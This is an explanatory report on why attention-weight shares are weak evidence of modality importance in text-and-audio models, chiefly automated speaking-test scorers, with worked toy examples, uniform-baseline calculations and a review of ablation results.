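# Attention Weights as Evidence of Modality Importance in Text-and-Audio Models

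## Attention weights and scorers that combine text with audio

Attention is a step in many neural networks that multiplies each part of the input by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so they look like percentages. When a network takes in more than one modality, or kind of input, a researcher can total the weights on each and report a split, such as 85% for text and 15% for audio. The modality with the larger share is not necessarily the more important one, because its importance depends on what the weights do inside the model.

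### From a recording to a mark

A speech scorer is a program that marks spoken answers in a language test. *Multi-Modal Automated Speech Scoring Using Attention Fusion* (Grover, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents one built for learners of English, mostly from the Philippines, whose recorded answers generally lasted less than two minutes. Two expert raters marked each answer, with a third to settle disagreements, and the model had to reproduce those marks.

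Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. On about five hours of non-native speech, the recogniser made roughly one error for every six words. Separately, software converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the voice has at each frequency over time, and cuts the spectrogram into frames of fixed size.

Each route then passes through an encoder, a network that turns a sequence of raw pieces into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position (a word of text or a frame of audio). The text encoder is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time, updating a running summary called its hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM does this once forwards and once backwards, then joins the two states at each position. The audio encoder first runs each frame through convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns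 in the sound, and then through its own bidirectional LSTM.

Because of this two-way reading, the hidden state at a word also contains information about other words. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes each state as holding information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the nearby words. In "no smoking", the vector at "smoking" already contains some information about "no", so an attention weight on that position applies to information from both words.

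The model then combines the two modalities, a step called fusion. Grover and colleagues join the text states to the audio states and apply attention to the result, which produces a single vector for the whole answer. A final layer turns this vector into a number on the test's scale of levels. Training adjusts the encoders, the attention step and the final layer together to reduce the squared difference between the model's score and the human score, without any labels for which words or frames should matter.

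Some more recent scorers use audio-language models, which are large language models that also take audio as input tokens. Fang, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Modality Limitations*, fine-tuned one to grade speech from the recording and the transcript together. Such a model repeats attention over many layers, but the basic operation is the same.

### How attention works

For each position t, the model first computes a score from the hidden state hₜ. In the scorer of Grover and colleagues this is the product of the state with a learned vector w:

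eₜ = hₜ · w

A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total over all positions:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The model multiplies each state by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the context vector:

c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

Last, an output layer turns the context vector into a mark. In the simplest case it is linear, with a learned vector u and a learned constant b:

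y = u · c + b

An invented example has three positions, two words and one audio frame. Each state has two numbers, and w = (1, 0), so a position's score is the first number in its state.

| Position | State h | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Second word | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Audio frame | (0, 4) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

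The context vector is 0.665 × (2, 0.5) + 0.245 × (1, 0.5) + 0.090 × (0, 4), which comes to (1.575, 0.815). With u = (0.2, 1) and b = 0, the mark is 0.2 × 1.575 + 0.815 = 1.13.

Weights are relative, so a position can lose weight because its own score fell or because another score rose, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The vectors w and u are different. The first number in each state determines how much weight the position gets, while the mark depends mostly on the second.

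In the translation system of Bahdanau and colleagues, the score also depends on the decoder's current state, so the weights change with every word of the translation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes the general form, in which a query (a vector representing the information relevant at that step) is compared with a key at each position to produce a score. Each resulting weight then multiplies a separate value vector. A simple speech scorer can omit the query and use the hidden state as both key and value.

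### Three questions inside "importance"

"The text was more important" can answer at least three different questions.

Allocation is about where the model put its weight. In the invented case the two words hold 91% and the audio frame 9%.

An input's contribution is the part of this particular mark that came from it. Because the output layer is linear, the mark of 1.13 is the sum of 0.60 from the first word, 0.17 from the second and 0.36 from the audio. The audio has 9% of the attention weight and supplies 32% of the mark. If the output layer were non-linear, there would be no single natural way to split the mark, and anyone reporting a contribution would have to say how they split it.

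Reliance is how much altering an input would change the output. Replacing the first word with one whose state is (1, 0.5), while leaving the other states alone, raises the mark from 1.13 to 1.21. If the original word is kept and the audio frame changes from (0, 4) to (0, 2), as it might with a flatter delivery, the mark falls from 1.13 to 0.95. The change to the audio frame, which has 9% of the weight, had about twice the effect of the change to the word, which has 67%. Different replacements would have given different results, so a statement about reliance is incomplete unless it specifies the alteration.

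Deleting a modality from the toy scorer's input changes the mark in proportion to that modality's attention share. Without the audio, the softmax spreads all the weight over the two words, and the mark falls by 0.28 to 0.85. Deleting the words instead raises the mark by 2.87 to 4. The ratio of these changes is 9 to 91, the same as the split of attention between audio and text. The match is exact for any numbers, provided that the scorer has one attention step, a linear output and encoders that keep the modalities separate. The mark is then an average of the text-only and audio-only marks, weighted by the attention shares, so deleting a modality moves it by that modality's share of the gap between the two. An audio-language model does not meet those conditions, and even where they hold, the result covers only deletion.

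Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make a related distinction between sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input changes the output, and saliency, which is the marginal effect of the actual input. A model can be sensitive at some position even though the word there made little difference. They object that attention weights describe one point in the computation, where they act on representations that may already have mixed in information from elsewhere. If the aim is to find which inputs mattered to a prediction, they see no reason to prefer attention to methods that trace the whole path from input to output.

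### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its "plausibility", which is how convincing people find it.

To show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its "explanation". It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them off the wrong answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. They argue that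 anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model and not need one.

The plausibility of a large share of attention on text in a speech scorer is not evidence about what the model computed. A large share is very plausible because a transcript shows vocabulary, grammar and relevance to the question.

Attention weights are faithful by construction as a record of allocation, since the model multiplies by them. That they also show contribution or reliance is a further claim, and Jacovi and Goldberg hold that researchers should test claims of built-in interpretability exactly as they would test any other explanation. They also point out that heat maps, which colour each part of the input by its supposed importance, assume that the parts contribute independently of one another. That assumption fits speech poorly. A long pause before a difficult word may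 deserve different treatment from a long pause in the middle of "thank you", in which case the effect depends on the words and the sound together.

Their paper allows for imperfect explanations. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails. The useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and researchers still have no settled way to answer it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

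### Why a speaking test needs to know

Speaking tests are meant to measure delivery (pronunciation, pace, rhythm, intonation) as well as content. ETS, the American testing organisation that runs the TOEFL English test, reserves the top mark in the test's interview task for answers that are on topic, well elaborated, well paced and easy to understand, with rhythm and intonation that convey meaning (*Speaking Scoring Guide*). Machines now apply such criteria. According to its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), ETS scores the spoken answers with an AI engine and uses human ratings to train and oversee it.

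That engine uses named features of speech. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025) lists words spoken per minute and pronunciation accuracy among them, so an outsider can at least see that the engine uses measures of delivery. An end-to-end scorer like the one Grover and colleagues built has no such list, which is much of the appeal of reading its attention weights.

Good agreement with human raters would not show which input a scorer relies on. Fang and colleagues trained one version of their scorer on transcripts alone and another on audio alone. The transcript version's delivery marks still had a correlation of 0.776 with the raters' marks, compared with 0.835 for the audio version. So a scorer's delivery marks can agree fairly well with the raters' even when it has no access to the audio, presumably because learners with good pronunciation tend to have good grammar too, and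 because poor pronunciation causes errors in the transcript. The audio version did better even on content, at 0.811 compared with 0.784. But the two versions were trained separately, so their results show how well a scorer can do with each input alone, and a model given both may use them quite differently.

Researchers have read attention weights as importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights to see which source words counted as more important for each translated word, and Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Grover and colleagues applied this reading to whole modalities, concluding from a split of about 85 to 15 between transcript and audio that the transcript is "much more important as compared to audio". By then, the use of attention as an explanation had already been disputed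 for text-only models in several papers from 2019.

The fact that text received most of the attention doesn't by itself show that text is the more important input, because attention weights only describe how attention was allocated. A test provider who has to show that delivery counts needs evidence of how much each input contributes to the score or how much the model relies on it. Inferring either from attention weights requires further assumptions about the model. The toy scorer met such assumptions for deletion but not for a change of voice.

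## How a text-to-audio attention percentage is computed

Researchers compute a text-to-audio split in one of three ways, depending on how the model combines its inputs. Some models have a single set of weights over all the words and audio frames, and researchers add up the weights for each modality to get the split. Others have one weight per modality, and those weights are the split. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have hundreds or thousands of sets of weights for every answer, and the split depends on which sets the researcher averages.

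### One softmax over all positions

In the speech scorer of Grover and colleagues, which has a single softmax over words and audio frames, the text share is:

text share = Σ (text positions) exp(eₜ) / Σ (all positions) exp(eₜ)

Suppose an answer has three words with scores of 2, 0.5 and 1.5, and four audio frames with scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials of the scores add up to 13.52 for the words and 6.37 for the frames, so the text share is 13.52 / 19.89, or 68%, and the audio share is 32%. The model computes the seven separate weights but not these two shares.

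Brousmiche, Rouat and Dupont (2021), in *Multi-level Attention Fusion Network for Audio-visual Event Recognition*, use the same formula for sound and pictures. They cut a video into ten one-second clips, take one audio vector and one visual vector from each, score the twenty vectors, and apply a single softmax to the scores. They interpret the weights as relevance. In a video of food frying, audio had the larger weight in most clips, but the largest single weight was on the visual vector of the last clip, where the food is clearly visible. They identify that clip as the most relevant.

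Some models attend to both words and sound but don't provide a text-to-audio percentage. *Multimodal Affective Analysis Using Hierarchical Attention Strategy with Word-Level Alignment* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an emotion classifier with one softmax over the words of an utterance and a separate one over the sound of each word. The text weights and the audio weights each sum to one, so their totals are always equal. Another version averages the two weights for each word and applies the result to a vector that already blends text and sound, so the weight cannot be divided between the modalities.

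### One weight for each modality

The second design first reduces each modality m to a single vector vₘ, for example by averaging its hidden states. A small network called a gate gives each vector a score sₘ, and a softmax over the modalities turns the scores into weights:

gₘ = exp(sₘ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

c = Σₘ gₘ vₘ

With only text and audio, the text weight is 1 / (1 + exp(s_audio − s_text)), so it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Text gets 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is higher by 1, and 88% when its score is higher by 2.

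The seven-position answer can also be run through this design. Averaging the three word states and scoring the result with the same vector w gives 1.33, which equals the mean of the three word scores because each score is a dot product with w. The same calculation gives 0.375 for the four frames. The gate then assigns 72% to text and 28% to audio, compared with 68% and 32% from the single softmax, even though the hidden states and scoring vector are the same. The number of frames no longer enters the calculation directly, since each modality is represented by one vector.

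*Modality Attention for End-to-End Audio-visual Speech Recognition* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early gate of this kind, which combines speech with video of the speaker. The gate scores each modality at every time step, and the scoring network can be an LSTM, which lets earlier steps influence the weights. A single percentage for a whole recording therefore requires averaging the weights over time.

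Other gates include inputs that are neither text nor audio. *Conversational Emotion Analysis via Attention Mechanisms* (2019) describes one that weights an utterance's audio, its text and a vector for the speaker's identity. If such a gate assigned 0.5 to text, 0.2 to audio and 0.3 to the speaker, text would receive 50% of the total weight but 71% of the weight on text and audio, and a paper could report either number as "the attention on text".

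### What researchers have concluded from published weights

*M2P2* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) predicts how many audience votes a speaker will gain or lose in a Chinese television debate, using the speaker's words, face and voice. Over ten trained versions of the model, the median weights were 0.42 for language, 0.33 for visuals and 0.24 for acoustics. Bai and colleagues conclude that language is the most important modality.

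These numbers look like the output of a gate, but they have a different origin. During training, three small reference models each try to predict the votes from one modality, and their errors on held-out data determine the weights:

target weight of m = exp(−β Lₘ) / Σₖ exp(−β Lₖ)

Here Lₘ is the mean squared error of the reference model for modality m, and β is a scaling factor. After each round of training, the current weight moves halfway towards this target. Every speech gets the same three weights, which reflect how well each modality predicts the votes on its own, not how much the combined model uses it.

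The weights also depend heavily on β, which Bai and colleagues set to 50 because that worked best on their validation data. If we treat the three medians as one set of weights and assume that the errors stay the same, doubling β to 100 would change the weights from 0.42, 0.33 and 0.24 to 0.51, 0.32 and 0.17.

Even the order of the weights is somewhat uncertain. When Bai and colleagues trained full models on one modality each, the error was 0.016 for language, 0.017 for voice and 0.019 for faces, so voice did better than faces, although faces have the larger weight in the combined model. The reference models use representations trained inside the combined model, which may explain the difference. The final network also receives an unweighted average of representations from all three modalities, which the weights don't cover.

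A model's wiring can favour one modality before training starts. Khullar and Arora (2020), in *MAST*, summarise instructional videos from a transcript, the sound and the pictures, with attention at three levels. The lowest level weights positions within each modality. The middle level weights audio against text in one pair and video against text in another, and the top level weights the two pairs against each other. Multiplying down the levels gives:

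text share = (weight of audio–text pair × text's weight in it) + (weight of video–text pair × text's weight in it)

Text is in both pairs, so an even split at every level would give text 50%, and audio and video 25% each. With evenly weighted pairs, all three would get equal shares only if the model weighted audio twice as heavily as text in the first pair, and video twice as heavily as text in the second.

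Khullar and Arora plot the weights for one sample video and observe that text "dominates the generation of the output summary", followed by video and then audio. They paired text twice to force more attention onto it, so the plot partly reflects that design choice. Their single-modality models give better evidence for the ordering. On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, the text model scored 40.0, the video model 34.2 and the audio model 28.9. These scores support text as the most informative input for this task, but they don't validate any particular attention percentage.

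More recent papers make similar claims about gates. In *Multi-Modal Sentiment Analysis with Dynamic Attention Fusion*, Abdulhalim, Albaghdadi and Farazi (2025) rate the sentiment of short video clips and describe their gate as weighting each modality by how informative it is. They give two conflicting formulas for the gate. One is a softmax over text, audio and video. The other applies a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to audio and video separately. With the sigmoid, audio could get a weight of 0.8 and video 0.6, and there would be no weight for text.

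They write that the weights offer insight into "which modalities drive each prediction", but they report no weights. Their accuracy figures suggest that audio contributed little. A text-only model separated positive from negative clips with 82.2% accuracy, and adding audio did not change that. Adding both audio and video raised it to 82.7%.

Singh, Kapse and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context-aware Modality Fusion Transformer (SCOUT)*, are much more explicit. Their model writes pathology reports from images of tissue and has no audio, but the same arithmetic would apply to text and sound. It combines three streams: small patches of the image, the slide as a whole, and a list of diagnostic concepts. The gate has a separate softmax over the three streams for every word of the report, every head (one of several parallel parts of the gate) and every feature, meaning each number in a head's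 vector. To get one figure per stream, they average over all of these:

contribution of m = mean of the gate weights for m over words, heads and features, in the last decoder layer

For most test cases this came to about 0.5–0.6 for patches, 0.25–0.31 for concepts and 0.14–0.22 for the slide. Singh and colleagues plot these values as "modality contributions", but warn that the values describe allocation inside the model and are not causal measures of importance.

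The warning is appropriate, because the training objective includes a term that rewards concentrated weights, and making that term stronger or weaker could change the averages. The streams also overlap, because the model builds the slide and concept streams by adjusting the patch features. Weight on the concept stream is therefore partly weight on information from the patches.

### Layers, heads and output tokens

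An audio-language model cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or short slices of sound. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights. It does so separately for every token, over that token and the ones before it. Writing A(i, j) for the weight that a head assigns to token j when updating token i, the audio share for that head and that token is:

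audio share = Σ (audio tokens j) A(i, j)

Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, compute the audio share of attention for Qwen2-Audio, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They measure attention only from the last token in the prompt, which gives 1,024 audio shares per question, one for each head. They then select the 20 heads whose audio share correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with whether the model answered correctly. Their combined score counts a head negatively if more attention to audio went with wrong answers, a distinction that a plain average over heads would lose.

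The percentage also depends on the choice of the attending token i. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, found that text tokens in layer 2 of Qwen3-Omni-30B direct 16.2% of their attention to audio. To rank the audio tokens against one another, they use only the attention among those tokens. In their prompts the audio comes before the question, and a token cannot attend to anything after it, so the audio tokens' attention can't depend on the question or go to its words. Averaging over all tokens in such a prompt, including the audio, will usually give a larger audio share than measuring from the answer.

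Layers can differ even more than tokens do. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to describe the images and sound in video clips, and tracked attention from the generated words. Audio received roughly 40–50% of that attention in the first six layers and close to none after that. In a 36-layer model, six layers at 45% and thirty at zero would average 7.5%. A paper could therefore correctly report either 45% or 7.5% for the same model and clips, depending on which layers it averaged.

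In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) average the attention weights over a chosen group of layers and all heads, rescale them so that the weights on the input tokens sum to one, and add them up over the generated tokens. The text share is the total on text divided by the total on text and non-text. For Qwen2-Audio on an emotion recognition task, the ratio of that share to the fraction of input tokens that were text was 1.32 in the first two layers, 1.99 in the middle two and 1.08 in the last two. Wu and colleagues state that such indices describe how attention is allocated and do not measure importance causally.

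A hypothetical model with two layers and two attention heads per layer is enough to show the whole problem. The weights below are for one generated token. The input includes a start token, which is a marker that carries no content.

| Head | Text | Audio | Start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
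| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Every row below uses those twelve weights. "Rescaling" means dropping the start token's weight and dividing the remaining weights by their total, so that text and audio sum to 100%.

| Averaging rule | Text share |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 only, average and then rescale | 28% |
| Layer 2 only, average and then rescale | 77% |
| All heads, average and then rescale | 44% |
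| All heads, rescale each and then average | 55% |
| All heads, count the start token as text | 62% |

The third and fourth rules differ only in the order of two steps, but they give different answers about which modality got more attention because the last head has 90% of its weight on the start token. If the researcher averages first, that head's remaining 10% barely affects the total. If the researcher rescales first, the 10% becomes a 90 to 10 split in favour of text, which counts as much as any other head's split.

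### What a paper has to state

To let someone else reproduce a percentage, a paper needs to give the following:

- **Positions counted.** "Text" might mean only the transcript, or it might include the instructions, the question and the words the model has already generated. An instruction to grade an answer is text, but it contains nothing the speaker said.
- **Padding.** Models often add empty positions to make all inputs equally long. Grover and colleagues pad each spectrogram to the length of the longest answer and do not state whether the attention step ignores the padding. In the seven-position example, two padding frames with scores of 0 would raise the audio share from 32% to 38%. Abdulhalim and colleagues, by contrast, state that they mask padding out.
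- **Special tokens.** These include start tokens and the markers that separate audio from text. The researcher can count them as text, report them separately or leave them out.
- **Attending tokens, layers and heads.** The paper should identify all three, and explain how it selected them if it did not use all of them.
- **Order of operations.** This covers whether rescaling came before or after averaging.
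- **Averaging over examples.** Khullar and Arora show one video, Singh and colleagues show the spread over test cases, and Bai and colleagues give medians over ten trained models. For generated answers, length matters too. If a 10-token answer has a text share of 90% and a 90-token answer has one of 50%, the mean is 70% per answer but 54% per token.

A paper can report all of these choices in a sentence or two, as in this example: "We averaged attention from the generated tokens over all heads in the last two layers, left out the instructions, special tokens and padding, and rescaled the rest so that the transcript and audio shares summed to 100%. The mean text share over 500 answers, each counted equally, was 70%."

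## A speaking-test scorer that gave text 85% of its attention

Grover and colleagues studied a speaking test that employers use to screen job applicants. Their model split its attention 85 to 15 between text and audio, which they took as a sign that the transcript was more important. But given the average answer lengths in their paper, a model with no preference for either modality would have produced almost the same split.

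### The test and its inputs

*Automated Speech Scoring System Under The Lens* (Bamdev, Grover and colleagues, 2021) describes the marking scheme for a speaking test with six prompts. Candidates have 30 seconds to prepare each answer and 60 to 120 seconds to give it. Raters consider delivery (pronunciation, rate of speech, hesitancy), language use (vocabulary and grammar) and topic development (coherence and completeness), then place the answer on the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The difficulty of the prompt caps the mark, so answers to prompt 1 can receive one of three levels, from A2 to high B1, and answers to prompt 4 one of five, from A2 to high B2.

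Grover and colleagues trained a separate model for each prompt, and each prompt had about 8,000 answers. They used 70% of the answers for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

The audio gives the attention step far fewer positions than the transcript does. Each recording has 16,000 samples per second, each column of the spectrogram starts 512 samples after the previous one, and a frame is 128 columns wide, so one frame covers:

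128 × 512 / 16,000 = 4.096 seconds

An average answer to prompt 1 lasts 57.7 seconds and has 100 words, so one audio position covers about as much speech as seven text positions.

### The reported shares

The text share ranges from 84.38% on prompt 3 to 89.53% on prompt 6. Grover and colleagues also break it down by grade for two of the prompts, and it rises with each grade, from 81.63% for A2 answers to 85.44% for high B1 on prompt 1, and from 87.20% for A2 to 89.69% for high B2 on prompt 4. They conclude that the transcript also becomes more important as the score goes up.

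Grover and colleagues plot the weights for parts of two answers to prompt 4, which is about smoking. The audio weights are high at filler words like "uh" and "um", at false starts and at pauses, and the text weights are high around words like "no smoking". This looks sensible, but the plots can't show which modality got more attention at a given moment, because each set of weights was rescaled separately to run from 0 to 1 over the answer. On prompt 4 an average frame has about 0.45% of the total weight, while the seven or so words in the same stretch of speech together have about 3.5%. The words could therefore have most of the weight even when the audio bar is at full height and the text bar is near the bottom.

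### The split that equal weights would give

The paper does not compare its shares with any baseline. The simplest is the uniform baseline, which is the share that text would get if every position received the same weight:

uniform baseline = words / (words + frames)

For prompt 1, 57.7 seconds of audio make 14.1 frames, so equal weights would give text 100 / 114.1, or 87.7%, of the attention. The reported share is slightly lower, at 84.89%.

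The table repeats this calculation for all six prompts. The durations, word counts and reported shares are from Grover and colleagues, and the columns marked "own calculation" were computed for this report. The calculation assumes that the model attends over words and frames in a single sequence, that padding gets no weight, and that an answer of average length represents all the answers to a prompt. The last column divides the average weight on a frame by the average weight on a word.

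| Prompt | Seconds | Words | Frames (own calculation) | Uniform baseline (own calculation) | Reported text share | Frame weight ÷ word weight (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 100 | 14.1 | 87.7% | 84.89% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 108 | 14.3 | 88.3% | 86.21% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 81.5 | 149 | 19.9 | 88.2% | 84.38% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 180 | 25.4 | 87.6% | 88.52% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 106.1 | 196 | 25.9 | 88.3% | 84.73% | 1.36 |
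| 6 | 55.9 | 110 | 13.6 | 89.0% | 89.53% | 0.94 |

Every reported share is within four percentage points of the baseline. On four of the six prompts the text share is below it, so an average audio frame got more weight than an average word. The weights could still be very uneven within each modality, because the shares are only totals.

The paper leaves some doubt about the first assumption. Grover and colleagues describe the fused states as a concatenation of the audio and text state vectors, which could be done in two ways. Putting one sequence after the other gives each word and each frame its own weight. Joining them by feature would merge an audio vector and a text vector into one longer vector at each time step, with a single weight for both, so there would be no split between audio and text to report. The paper reports a split and plots separate weights for audio and text, so the sequences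 were probably joined end to end. The paper doesn't explain how the weights were summed.

Padding matters more. If attention also covers the zeros that pad each spectrogram, the number of audio positions goes up. For prompt 1, padding to 60 seconds would barely change the baseline, at 87.2%, but padding to 120 seconds would lower it to 77.3%, well below the reported share. Padding the transcripts would raise the baseline, to 91.1% with 150 text positions and 60 seconds of audio.

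So we can't tell from the paper whether this model favoured words or frames. The way the designers divided the input could produce a text share of about 85% without any preference for text. If they had made the frames half as wide, equal weights would have given text 78% on prompt 1, with the same recordings and transcripts.

The lengths do not explain why the prompts differ. The baselines span only 1.4 points, while the reported shares span 5.2, and prompt 4 has the lowest baseline but the second-highest reported share. The models might have learned to treat the prompts differently. The differences could also come from chance in training, since each prompt had its own model and the paper does not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

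### Why the text share rises with the grade

Grover and colleagues attribute the trend to recognition errors. They looked at samples of low-scoring answers and found the speech harder to understand, which led to more errors in the transcript. They think these errors caused the model to shift some of its attention to the audio.

A simpler explanation is that stronger speakers say more words. Recording time is limited, so a faster speaker adds text positions without adding many audio positions, and text's share of attention goes up even if the model treats each word and frame as before.

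We can calculate from the size of the trend how many extra words this would take. If the recording length and the weight of a frame relative to a word are the same at every grade, the ratio of text to audio attention is proportional to the number of words. On prompt 1, the overall ratio is 84.89 to 15.11, or 5.62, for an average of 100 words. For A2 answers, it is 81.63 to 18.37, or 4.44, which corresponds to 79 words.

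| Prompt | Grade | Reported text share | Words that would produce it (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 | 81.63% | 79 |
| 1 | Low B1 | 83.52% | 90 |
| 1 | High B1 | 85.44% | 104 |
| 4 | A2 | 87.20% | 159 |
| 4 | Low B1 | 87.52% | 164 |
| 4 | High B1 | 88.26% | 175 |
| 4 | Low B2 | 88.97% | 188 |
| 4 | High B2 | 89.69% | 203 |

These are modest differences. On prompt 1 the weakest speakers would have to produce about 1.4 words per second and the strongest about 1.8.

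There is good evidence that better candidates on this test say more. Grover and colleagues report a correlation of 0.35 between score and text length, which they offer as a sign that length did not sway the raters. Bamdev and colleagues, using nearly the same set of answers, found that the human score had a correlation of 0.38 with the number of words and 0.44 with words per second. They also trained a model on the number of words alone, and it predicted grades with some success on every prompt, most of all on prompt 1. Neither paper gives the average word count at each grade, so the counts in the table can't be checked directly.

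Both explanations may be partly right, and they overlap because a recogniser that struggles with unclear speech can miss words, which also leaves fewer text positions. One could separate the two by comparing answers with the same number of words and frames but different error rates. If the text share still fell as errors increased, the model would be responding to transcript quality.

The number of words also makes it harder to treat text as a measure of content and audio as a measure of delivery. Rate of speech is part of delivery in this test's marking scheme, and when everyone has the same time to speak, it can be worked out from the length of the transcript. A scorer could therefore give credit for pace without using the audio.

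### Replacing the voice with noise

Grover and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They kept the transcripts, replaced the audio with white noise, and measured how well the model's grades still agreed with the human ones.

Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two sets of grades on an ordered scale of N levels:

κ = 1 − Σ W(i, j) O(i, j) / Σ W(i, j) E(i, j), where W(i, j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

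O(i, j) is the number of answers that got grade i from the human and grade j from the model. E(i, j) is the number expected if each had kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them independently of the other. W is the penalty for a disagreement. It grows with the square of the difference between the grades, so the penalty for an error of two levels is four times that for an error of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

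They ran the test on prompts 1 and 4. In a second version, a speech synthesiser read the transcript aloud, so the audio had the same words as the text but not the candidate's voice. The table shows both results alongside those of separate models trained only on text or only on audio.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio share of attention | 15.11% | 11.48% |
| Kappa, combined model with real audio | 0.529 | 0.586 |
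| Kappa, combined model with white noise | 0.446 | 0.399 |
| Kappa, combined model with synthetic voice | 0.420 | 0.388 |
| Kappa, separate text-only model | 0.473 | 0.564 |
| Kappa, separate audio-only model | 0.302 | 0.454 |
| Kappa, two human raters | 0.676 | 0.785 |

White noise lowered kappa by 0.083 (16%) on prompt 1 and by 0.187 (32%) on prompt 4. The larger loss was on prompt 4, where audio had the smaller share of attention. The pattern was the same when Grover and colleagues tuned the cut-off points for rounding the model's output to a grade, with kappa falling from 0.550 to 0.487 on prompt 1 and from 0.606 to 0.409 on prompt 4.

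On prompt 4, audio received 11% of the attention, but replacing it reduced the scorer's agreement with human graders by a third. This is evidence against using audio's share of attention to measure how much the scorer relies on audio.

On prompt 4, adding audio to the text-only model raised kappa by only 0.022, from 0.564 to 0.586, so the audio contained little useful information that the transcript lacked. But the combined model with noise did far worse than the text-only model, even though both had the same transcripts. The combined model had learned to use the audio, so noise made its grades less accurate. A modality can therefore add little accuracy and still have a large effect on the grades.

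The noise itself may have caused part of the loss, since it was unlike anything in the training data and could have distorted the marks as well as removing information. Grover and colleagues suggest something similar for the synthetic voice, which varied little and sounded closer to a native speaker, while the model had learned only from non-native speakers. Kappa also falls if every mark drops by the same amount, even if the candidates' ranking doesn't change, and the paper reports no other measure for these tests.

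Another possibility is that the noise hid how long the candidate had spoken. When recordings are padded to a fixed length, an encoder can infer the duration from where the padding starts. *SIGMA* (2026) gives an example from a model that estimates the severity of depression from clinical interviews. Some inputs seemed to predict severity on their own only when the encoder could process the padding, and their accuracy then approached that of a baseline that used only the interview's length.

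The largest gap in the experiment is the lack of a matching test that replaced the transcripts and kept the audio. Without one, nobody can say whether this scorer relied more on text or on audio. Two prompts are also too few to establish a relationship between attention share and reliance, although a single clear exception is enough to show that a smaller share doesn't guarantee a smaller effect.

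The best evidence for the paper's conclusion is therefore the comparison between the single-modality models. The text-only model beat the audio-only model on all six prompts, with an average kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.35. This supports the claim that the transcript was the more informative input for these encoders and this amount of data, and would support it equally well if the attention split had been 50 to 50.

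### Later scorers get more from the audio

Newer speech scorers have mostly reversed that result. Fang and colleagues made their transcript-only and audio-only graders from Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft language model that accepts text, images and audio. The table shows how well these graders, and a version trained on both inputs, correlate with human marks.

| Aspect | Transcript only | Audio only | Both |
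|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.784 | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| Delivery | 0.776 | 0.835 | 0.831 |
| Language use | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.840 |
| Overall | 0.776 | 0.836 | 0.841 |

The model performs nearly as well with audio alone as with both inputs, and marginally better on delivery. The test set had only 248 answers, so a gap of 0.005 in the overall mark means little. The paper also reports the combined model's overall correlation as 0.841 in one place and 0.846 in another. The gap of 0.060 between audio and transcript is much larger.

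The same research group ran this comparison on the Speak & Improve corpus, a public collection of 315 hours of learners' speech. In *The NTNU System at the S&I Challenge 2025 SLA Open Track* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2025), the correlation with human marks was 0.796 with both inputs together, 0.793 with audio alone and 0.759 with transcripts alone. The root mean squared errors, on a scale from 2.0 to 5.5, were 0.412, 0.428 and 0.463 in the same order.

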